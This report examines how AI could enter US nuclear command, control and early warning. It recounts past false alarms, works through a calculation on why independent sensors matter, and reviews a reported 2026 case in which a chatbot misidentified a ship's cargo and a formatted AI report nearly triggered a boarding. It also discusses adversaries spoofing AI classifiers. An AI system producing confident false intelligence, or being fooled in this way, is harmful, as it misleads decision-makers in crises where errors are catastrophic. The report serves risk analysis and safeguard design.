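# Institutions for nuclear security as technology changes: AI, nuclear command and control, and existing safeguards

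## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made, and where AI can enter

In the broad sense, nuclear security means protecting nuclear weapons, material, plants and launch decisions against theft, sabotage, error and unauthorised use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses the term more narrowly, for material and facilities. The broad sense also covers dangers such as leaders believing a false warning of attack, or someone ordering a launch without authority.

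Much of the protection for nuclear weapons is physical, such as vaults, coded locks and hardened radios. But a coded lock stops only people who lack the code, so institutions must decide who holds it, test the lock, record who opens it and hold named people accountable if the wrong person does. The US military, for example, vets everyone in the nuclear mission through a Personnel Reliability Program. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment concedes that the programme has had lapses, but thinks its principle is sound for people who work with artificial intelligence (AI) in sensitive posts. Panda also argues that some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, came less from the bomb itself than from misperception, poor communication and organisational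 failings. If that is right, a better machine removes only part of the danger, and it can add some back by changing how the people around it behave.

### Always and never

Under the US always/never rule, nuclear weapons must always work when the president validly orders their use (positive control) and must never work otherwise (negative control). Nuclear surety is the US programme for keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) treats the always/never rule as the one thing that stays fixed while the technology around it changes.

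Either demand would be easy to meet alone. A warhead in a sealed vault would never go off by mistake, and a warhead that any nearby officer could fire would nearly always be available. But measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet. A lock that needs a code from high command protects against a rogue crew, but it also prevents a loyal crew from firing if an attack has destroyed high command or the radio link. Delegating authority to lower commanders solves that problem but gives more people the power to launch. Warning sensors involve a similar trade-off, since setting them to react to fainter signals means they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

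Hays thinks better verification software could serve both the "always" half and the "never" half, by confirming that an order is genuine and by detecting signs of tampering. But designers built the coded locks to slow the process down and leave room for a last human check, while engineers usually tune AI systems for speed, which mostly serves the "always" half. A proposal to speed up a step therefore also needs to explain how it would affect the "never" half.

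### From detection to launch

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, meaning who may order what and by which procedure. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of sensors, computers, links and command posts through which that authority is exercised. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. He adds that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. The distinction matters for AI because a state can keep NC2 entirely human, with a president who alone gives the order, and still put AI into the NC3 equipment that determines what the president sees.

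In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Hays reconstructs what would happen in a large attack roughly as follows.

1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of missile launches, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England track what is coming. The system requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a rule called dual phenomenology.
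2. Officers hold a first conference over secure lines to assess the warning data.
3. If the signs of an attack firm up, a missile attack conference follows. These conferences link the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces. Each follows a script, so that participants pass on the critical facts, record decisions and complete the required checks.
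4. The president chooses among plans that the military has prepared in advance, or options that planners have adapted to the crisis, and proves his or her identity with codes from a card.
5. The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several routes at once. One of them is a very-low-frequency radio signal from aircraft, which can reach submerged submarines.
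6. Crews authenticate the message with sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together before a launch. Most of the weapons also carry a coded lock.

A bomber can turn back after this. A ballistic missile cannot.

An intercontinental missile may give as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning, according to Hays, and a regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missile only minutes. Everything on the list has to fit into that time if the president wants to launch before the warheads land (launch on warning). The president can take longer if enough forces can survive the attack to retaliate afterwards, and missile submarines are the most likely to survive. The US government is deliberately unclear about whether it would launch on warning or wait. In other crises, as Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. The half-hour limit applies only to the most demanding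 scenario, and a tool that makes sense there may be a poor choice when leaders have more time.

### Which AI, and where the human stands

"AI" covers very different kinds of software. Missile warning already depends on the oldest kind, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes such systems identifying a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then passing the result to human operators to validate. Rule-based software is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. Mishra and Reiner report that security planners have historically preferred systems with those qualities.

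A narrow classifier learns its rule from labelled examples. Engineers might train one on many heat signatures, for instance, so that it can tell missile plumes from background clutter. It can do that one job very well, but because nobody wrote the rule down, it is harder to know how it will treat a signal unlike any in its training data. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to produce text and will respond to almost any request, so nobody can list in advance all the inputs to test. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A classifier that fails puts the wrong label on a signal, while a language model may write a fluent and persuasive summary with one false sentence in it.

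The same kind of software can be used with different forms of human control. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person intervenes. The difference matters more when there is less time to decide, because an on-the-loop system will act if its supervisor is distracted or hesitates, while an in-the-loop system will not.

US officials have not been consistent about whether humans will be in the loop or on the loop. In its 2025 statement to Congress, Strategic Command promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Air Force and Space Force officers at a symposium that year stressed that humans would be in or at least on the loop, which is a weaker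 commitment. They were firm, however, that only the president would decide on use.

Even the stronger version can provide little protection. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, told the same symposium that a human must be in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and corrupted data may show no sign of corruption. The concern is valid, but a person who sees only the machine's output is no better placed to notice the corruption. The human check is useful when the person has another source to compare with the output, the time to compare them and the authority to reject it. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and expects stress and time pressure to make it worse.

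### Eight places where AI could enter

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations. They listed eight areas where AI could be brought into nuclear systems. Five are the standard functions of NC2 in US doctrine: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force management and force direction. The other three are research and development, communications, and diagnostics and maintenance. In an essay for the meeting, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, placed the five doctrinal functions on a spectrum of risk against benefit.

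Maintenance is among the safer uses of AI. Software learns from past breakdowns to predict which part is likely to fail next, and a wrong prediction leads to a needless repair or a missed fault that a technician can still find by inspection. Force management, which covers logistics, training and readiness, resembles large civilian operations, and Long rates the added risk there as modest or negligible. AI might prevent lapses like the Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons and components in 2007. Long also suggests that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps on their own, could keep cryptographic keys and software up to date. That use deserves more suspicion than Long gives it, because secure communication depends on those keys, and an error in this seemingly routine task could block a valid order or weaken the protection against a false one.

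Errors in research and development cause harm slowly, and specialists have time to review the work. AI could speed up weapon design and the simulation of ageing warheads, but only for states with data to train it on. The United States has the largest record of nuclear tests, so Long expects AI to benefit the oldest nuclear powers most and to have little effect on the spread of weapons to new states. China has ample computing power but few past tests, and it could be an exception if it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing.

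Planning is already partly automated. Machine learning does much of the first sorting of satellite images at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the military picks many of its targets, nuclear and conventional, from such images. Long sees no risky results so far and thinks the tools may help avoid errors like the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, counts planning and predictive maintenance among the areas where AI could improve safety and efficiency, provided that avoiding catastrophe and keeping human judgment in critical decisions come first. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That would help planners, but it would also leave less time for the other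 side to call or for the facts to change. One roundtable panellist, speaking about delay in general, said that slow human channels can help to calm a crisis.

Neuman wants AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order when some communication links are down or compromised, a choice too complex for a human operator to make in the moment. Long puts this use at the lower end of risk. That reasoning holds as long as the software only carries the message, because crews still authenticate the order themselves. A routing error can delay a real order but should not be able to create a false one, so the threat is mostly to the "always" half of the rule.

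Specialists disagree about how AI would affect situation monitoring, which ranges from missile warning to judging world events. Long argues that US warning is already highly automated and that AI could combine sensor data with records of past launches and intelligence about an adversary's readiness. Long also argues that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in the existing system. Roundtable participants worried that using AI to merge early-warning data could raise the risk of accidental error. Hays thinks AI could help by making data clearer, which would leave more time for longer conferences with more people, but could also mislead everyone at once if opponents deceived the software.

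Long is right that the existing system is the proper comparison, but the evidence for making it is limited. There are many recorded missile tests to learn from but no recorded large-scale nuclear attack, so a system can perform very well on all the known data and still be untested on such an attack. Where the software is used also matters. A classifier that improves the radar data leaves the satellites as an independent check, but a program that merges both streams into a single verdict, together with intelligence that might be wrong, can weaken the separation that dual phenomenology is meant to preserve.

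Participants saw the possibility of extreme risk in decision-making. Long describes how AI could enter this process gradually. US presidents already have a decision aid, a binder known as the Black Book. The same pages could be put on a tablet, which could then be linked to other databases, then predict what the president was trying to find out, and then recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Each step is defensible by itself because human advisers already do all of this, but Long thinks each one probably adds risk. A rule that only forbids AI from launching weapons would permit every step, because the machine never makes the decision.

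AI's possible roles vary most in force direction, the carrying out of the order. They range from helping to get messages through to having the authority to launch. Long's hardest case lies between these. If a missile fails at launch, AI could work out whether another can cover its target, and what that would leave uncovered. This might let a state manage with fewer weapons, but software would also be redesigning a nuclear attack while it was under way. Long places that at the risky end even if the system must first receive a presidential authorisation, as a human operator would.

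Across the eight, the risk depends mainly on how much time there is between an error and the harm it would cause, and on whether anyone has independent means of finding the error in that time. The software's sophistication matters much less. A mediocre program for predicting faulty valves is tolerable, but even an excellent one for advising a president in a ten-minute conference may not be. Tools also get moved from one job to another. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks", which would require new review, testing and authorisation before a tool approved for support work could take on a more sensitive job.

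Shanahan adds that AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems affects the information that nuclear decision-makers receive, and they may not know it. An inventory of nuclear functions can easily miss this route. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports for an unrelated purpose, and the summary might end up in an assessment that planners rely on. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

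### What is in use now

The public record is thin, and the sources seem at first to conflict. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been part of nuclear systems for decades, and participants at the 2026 roundtable also assumed that AI was already in parts of NC3. But Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures.

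Much of this disagreement is about what counts as AI. If hand-written rules for recognising a missile launch count, then warning systems have used AI since the Cold War. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the existing US warning systems semi-automated and treats AI as a possible improvement to how they process, verify and present information. Newer tools do exist in related work. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has used a system called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

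Shanahan's statement looks too strong as a description of US intentions. Six months earlier Strategic Command had told Congress of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in its nuclear systems architecture, and Neuman had said that AI must be part of the next generation of NC3. The official position is that AI will inform and speed up human decisions but not make them, and Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, now head of Strategic Command, likewise said AI would not replace humans in key decisions but could supply decision-support tools and wargaming systems that model missions quickly.

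The military may want an AI tool without funding or deploying it. Scharre and Depp (2026), who study military AI, judged in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, including on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and it had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. By contrast, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on contracts, government documents and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used in the Iran campaign is now coming to the nuclear arsenal, especially in tools for predicting a launch and finding ways to prevent it.

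Both accounts can be true, because tools for predicting a launch are largely intelligence tools, and Scharre and Depp see the Pentagon pressing ahead with AI in intelligence analysis, among other areas. Even if the Pentagon gives nuclear AI a low priority, a good deal of AI could still influence nuclear decisions by the indirect route Shanahan describes.

Far less is known about other states. China agreed publicly with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic retaliation system in the Cold War. Neither fact shows what software Chinese or Russian command posts use today. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that states may be unable to verify that others keep their weapons under human control. Even in the United States,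 the directives for certifying NC3 systems are classified. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear-armed states require their military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and their steps to limit the risks, subject to independent audits.

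## Early warning: how false alarms are caught

Early warning means detecting and assessing a missile attack before the warheads arrive. The American system is unusually well documented because it raised several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, which the Pentagon, congressional auditors and two senators investigated. The senators' report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes step by step how the system worked. Engineers have replaced much of the equipment since then, but the steps are largely the same.

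### From sensor to conference

Infrared satellites give the first sign of a launch, and computers compare the heat the satellites detect with the signatures of earlier launches. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere look similar in infrared, so engineers have to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming duty officers with irrelevant detections. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

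Radar then looks for the missile itself. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, describes how the first large warning radars worked. They formed a northern chain called the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Each search antenna was bigger than a football field tilted on its edge and sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer could use the missile's position, course and speed to estimate its path and predict where it would land, to within about 300 miles.

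Dual phenomenology is useful because the two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes. A fire on the ground may look like a rocket plume to a heat sensor, but it puts nothing in space for a radar to track. A dead satellite returns a radar echo but has no burning motor for a heat sensor to detect. The United States had only the radar half of this check until 1971, when its first operational infrared satellite went into orbit. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, an official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that supporters of the satellites expected them to extend the warning of a missile coming over the North Pole from 15 minutes to perhaps 27, and to confirm or contradict the radars.

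Confirming a warning with a second sensor takes time. In 1980 the northern radars would have detected intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. Such a delay matters most when the missiles come from a submarine near the coast, because there is less time to check the first warning before they land.

People assess the data in a series of conference calls. In 1980 there were three levels:

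1. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and a backup centre in Maryland. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
2. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It could also order first steps to help forces survive an attack.
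3. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

Very few events got past the first level. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Four threat assessment conferences followed. By October 1980, when the senators reported, nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

Two of the four concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts how the Pentagon rang William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, who wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left. In March 1980 the Soviets launched four missiles in a submarine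 exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to reach North America. A memorandum that the State Department later published shows that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The other two came from faults in NORAD's computers.

### The moon, 1960

The Greenland radar had been operating for only a few days when the moon rose through its fan-shaped beams on 5 October 1960. NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. The designers had not anticipated that the radar would be powerful enough to pick up echoes from the moon.

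Officers had no satellites to consult, so they had to find the error in the radar data. The computer should have predicted impact points for real missiles but had predicted none, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. The timing was also wrong for a missile. Ray notes that the object took 20 minutes to get from the lower radar fan to the upper one. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives a more alarming version, in which NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The official histories agree that the alarm was serious but describe a calm response.

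Engineers then added a filter to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer. More false alarms soon followed, first from vehicles driving near the antennas and from test equipment, and then from satellites and their debris. Engineers fixed each problem separately, with measures that included interference suppressors for the vehicles and a modification in July 1961 that screened out satellites. These fixes made the radar more reliable, but engineers learned of each cause only after it had set off an alarm.

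### The test scenario, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display falsely showed a mass missile raid. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what had happened in a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter dated 20 November. Odom forwarded it to Brzezinski the next day, remarking that it added little but that Carter should have a chance to read it, if only for the record (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

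A simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, test software had somehow transferred the scenario to the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the collection describes as a distortion, and the incident is still known for the tape. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

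Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Dual phenomenology worked here because SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly. If all of it had come through NORAD's computer, the satellites and radars would both have appeared to show an attack.

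Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists say that bomber and missile forces also went on alert, but Brown's memorandum says that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and nobody ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, so his version is probably more accurate.

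The best-known story about this alarm has a similar problem. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called back to say it was a false alarm. Brown mentions no such call.

NORAD barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. It then built a separate test centre away from its headquarters, at a cost of $16 million according to the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress (GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981)). NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the incident, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

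### The chip, 1980

The next failure was in the equipment that sent NORAD's assessments to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June it showed 2 missiles, then 200, and SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. NORAD installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the error when it recurred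 on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The officers had several reasons to doubt the displays. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own screen got its information by another route and never showed the false data. The people at NORAD could therefore check the warning against independent information, but they could not see the data their system was sending to everyone else.

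The reforms dealt with each of these weaknesses. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and added error-checking codes and a display of outgoing messages. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

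Hart and Goldwater said that "in no way" could anyone claim these incidents had come close to causing war, since people had evaluated the data correctly and stopped anything irrevocable. GAO officials testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' view is more convincing for those particular days, but both faults occurred when no Soviet missiles were in the air and there was no acute crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who blames the organisation more than the chip, points out that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension might have had worse results. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since Soviet test launches had set off a separate conference less than three months before the chip failed.

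False alarms can also make people slow to believe a real one. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. The senators asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of bad data, but they did not find an answer.

### Petrov, 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Inter Press Service quotes his reasoning that nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

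This case has much less documentary evidence than the American ones. In the usual account, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket plumes, and engineers later reduced the problem by checking against a satellite in a different orbit. Both claims rest largely on what participants said afterwards. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that only the doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching. That probably overstates his role, since his job was to report to superiors, who would still have had to decide whether to launch.

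Petrov's decision still mattered, because his superiors might well have believed a confirmed warning. According to a declassified US report that The World describes, Soviet leaders thought the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly to strike first. Petrov also assumed, sensibly, that an American first strike would be large, but a small first salvo aimed at Soviet command posts would have looked much like what he saw.

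### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's doubt makes sense statistically. When attacks are very rare, most alarms from even an excellent sensor will be false. The example below uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose a sensor picks up 10,000 ambiguous events a year and wrongly classifies 1 in 10,000 of them as an attack. Suppose too that it detects 99.9% of real attacks, and that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. On average, each year brings:

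- false alarms: 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1
- real alarms: 1/1,000 × 0.999 = 0.000999

The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore 0.000999 ÷ (1 + 0.000999), or about 0.1%. About 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false, even though the sensor raises no alarm for 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless events.

Now add a second sensor that is just as good and makes its mistakes independently. Both will misread the same event only once in 10,000 × 10,000 events:

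- false agreements: 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.0001 a year
- real agreements: 1/1,000 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.000998 a year

The chance that an agreed warning is real is 0.000998 ÷ (0.000998 + 0.0001), or about 91%. Requiring agreement is a very good tradeoff because it lowers the detection rate only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

But suppose that 10% of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in a computer they share. One false alarm a year then means 0.1 shared false alarms a year, or one every ten years. The other 90% still coincide by chance now and then:

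- false agreements: 0.1 + (10,000 × 0.00009 × 0.00009) = 0.100081 a year
- real agreements: 0.000998 a year, as before

The chance that an agreement between the two sensors is real falls to 0.000998 ÷ 0.101079, or about 1%, which removes nearly all the benefit of the second sensor. With these numbers, agreement is more likely to be real than false only if shared causes account for fewer than about 1 in 1,100 false alarms.

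Ten percent is a plausible guess. Of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, two came from faults in NORAD's computers, downstream of every sensor. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that shared faults happen. The officers caught both because they could check the sensor data without relying on the shared computer.

The result also depends heavily on the chance of attack. If officers put the chance of an attack during a tense week at 1 in 100, then by their estimate an alarm from the same single sensor is real about 34% of the time (0.00999 real alarms against about 0.019 false ones). Taking an alarm more seriously in a crisis is rational but also dangerous, because the 1 in 100 is a human guess, and Soviet leaders in 1983 may have been guessing much too high.

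Real officers get more information than a yes or no from each sensor. They can consider how many missiles there seem to be, where they came from and whether the pattern makes sense.

### The case for AI sensor fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) think it reasonable to assume that the US will use AI-driven fusion in strategic warning to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. Because much of the system is classified, they infer this from official statements and planning documents. They offer no test results.

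The best argument for using AI is that a program trained on thousands of past events might separate plumes from clutter more accurately than fixed thresholds do, which would make it easier to choose a sensitivity. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that AI makes each sensor's false alarms ten times rarer and that the sensors remain independent. Alarms on which the sensors agree would then be real about 99.9% of the time, instead of 91%.

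AI could also give people more time to deliberate by confirming or dismissing a detection sooner, but this benefit may be smaller than it sounds. In the incidents of 1979 and 1980, officers suspected an error almost at once and spent most of the remaining time tracing its source and making sure that every command post agreed. On 3 June 1980 that took about half an hour. A simple program that compared each display with the raw sensor feeds would probably have helped them more than a better classifier.

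One objection is the lack of data on real attacks. Test launches are only a partial substitute. Wainstein and colleagues report that a radio-based system detected 198 of 210 Soviet missile tests in 1966 and 1967. A large attack, however, might include hundreds of launches, decoys, jamming and explosions in space. Recent wars provide some data on real salvos. Hays mentions Israel's interception of Houthi missiles in space and the exchanges between India and Pakistan, though he presents them as new problems for the warning system. A model trained on regional missile attacks could misjudge an intercontinental one. It could also mistake a harmless event for an attack if its training data included nothing similar, as the Greenland radar did with the moon.

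An opponent might also try to deceive the system, either to hide an attack or to fake one in order to provoke a reaction or discredit the system. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could spoof or black out the early radars, but that officers could treat the interference itself as a sign of attack. To fake an attack that shows up on both satellites and radars, an opponent has to imitate a rocket's heat and also put something in space that returns the right radar echo. If a single model weighs all the data, the opponent may only need to find a combination of signals that the model misreads. False heat alone might be enough if the model has learned to give more weight to the satellites than to the radars.

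Shared errors are the most serious objection. Suppose a single model replaces the two separate judgments and is ten times better than either of the old sensors. It would produce 0.1 false alarms a year, so about 1% of its alarms would be real. That is better than one old sensor but far worse than the 91% for two independent ones. To match that 91%, the model could make only one mistake in 100 million ambiguous events. At 10,000 events a year, that is one mistake every 10,000 years on average, so no realistic test could show that the model was that good.

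This argument still allows some fusion, since the calculation above combines two separate verdicts. Engineers call this simple form late fusion. In early fusion, one model takes in the raw data from every sensor. This may be more accurate on familiar events, because the model can match details such as the timing of a plume and the start of a radar track. But a single flaw in the model or its training data can corrupt the whole assessment, and automation bias would make officers slower to question it.

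### Keeping the sensors independent

For nuclear warning, late fusion is the better choice, even if it is somewhat less accurate in tests. Each type of sensor should have its own classifier, and no classifier should receive another's output. Separate teams should build the classifiers, using different hardware and training data. Classifiers trained on events labelled by the same earlier system could inherit the same mistakes.

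A fusion program could still compare the results and flag disagreements. It should not count as a second sensor, because it adds no new evidence. It should not be able to delete a detection, because a model that can suppress false alarms can also suppress a real one. Every command post should keep a direct feed, bypassing the fusion program, from at least one sensor of each type. In 1980 only the satellites and the coastal radars fed all four posts directly, while data from the northern radars went through NORAD.

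Classifiers should also not use intelligence about an adversary's intentions. If a model raises its estimate because of a political crisis, and officers then take the alarm more seriously because of the same crisis, the crisis is counted twice. It is safer for the software to report what the sensors detected and for people to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm.

Engineers need to look for shared errors even in systems designed to be independent. Full false alarms are too rare to compare, but engineers could run both classifiers on years of archived events and check whether they give unusually high scores to the same harmless ones. They could also introduce faults into shared clocks, power supplies and message formats at a test centre with no connection to the live system. Such tests cannot prove that two sensors will never fail together, which is one reason a network of old and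 new sensors is difficult to certify.

The officers who decide whether the country is under attack need some independence too. Hart and Goldwater recommended that they remain separate from those responsible for the response. A single AI system that assessed a possible attack and suggested how to retaliate would undermine that separation, even if different officers still did the two jobs.

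## AI advice to decision-makers: what experiments show

Once officers have judged a warning real, or a crisis worsens without one, someone has to tell the leader what is happening and what the choices are. An AI tool can influence that conversation even if it has no authority to launch. If it reduces 400 intelligence reports to one page, what it leaves out affects what the reader knows. If it drafts the list of options, the leader will probably pick one of them, and an unlisted option, such as waiting an hour, may never come up. The tool also affects the pace, because advisers who need twenty minutes have trouble being heard when options arrive in two.

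In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, suggests that AI could combine intelligence a few minutes faster than people can, which might give a president time for a more prudent decision. It could also track which targets other strikes had already destroyed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, argues in the same conversation that AI has to run throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. That separation is harder to maintain than McGuire suggests, because even a factual report that a target is already destroyed removes an option, and a president in a shelter cannot check it in person.

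Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with faster information during a crisis, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation.

### Epistemic capture

In a September speech, *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe to be true, rather than from AI with direct authority over weapons. He thinks the most advanced models increase automation bias and also introduce epistemic capture, which he describes as "more insidious".

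A person with automation bias has other evidence but disregards it. On the natural reading of Shanahan's term, a captured leader no longer has that evidence. The briefing, the map and the estimate of the adversary's intentions have all passed through AI models, so comparing them provides no independent check. Training might reduce automation bias, but it would do little for someone with no independent source to consult.

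AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders trust their own judgment too much to ever blindly follow a machine's contrary advice on the most important decision of their lives. That is probably true when a leader recognises that the advice comes from a machine.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes an AI error in spring 2026 that went unnoticed until the US military was about to board a Chinese ship. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, as summarised in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot some intelligence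 about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

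The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because a claim that would invite some doubt in a chat window looks as if it has been through the usual checks when it appears in the usual format. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the whole episode happened under direct human supervision.

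The account relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted.

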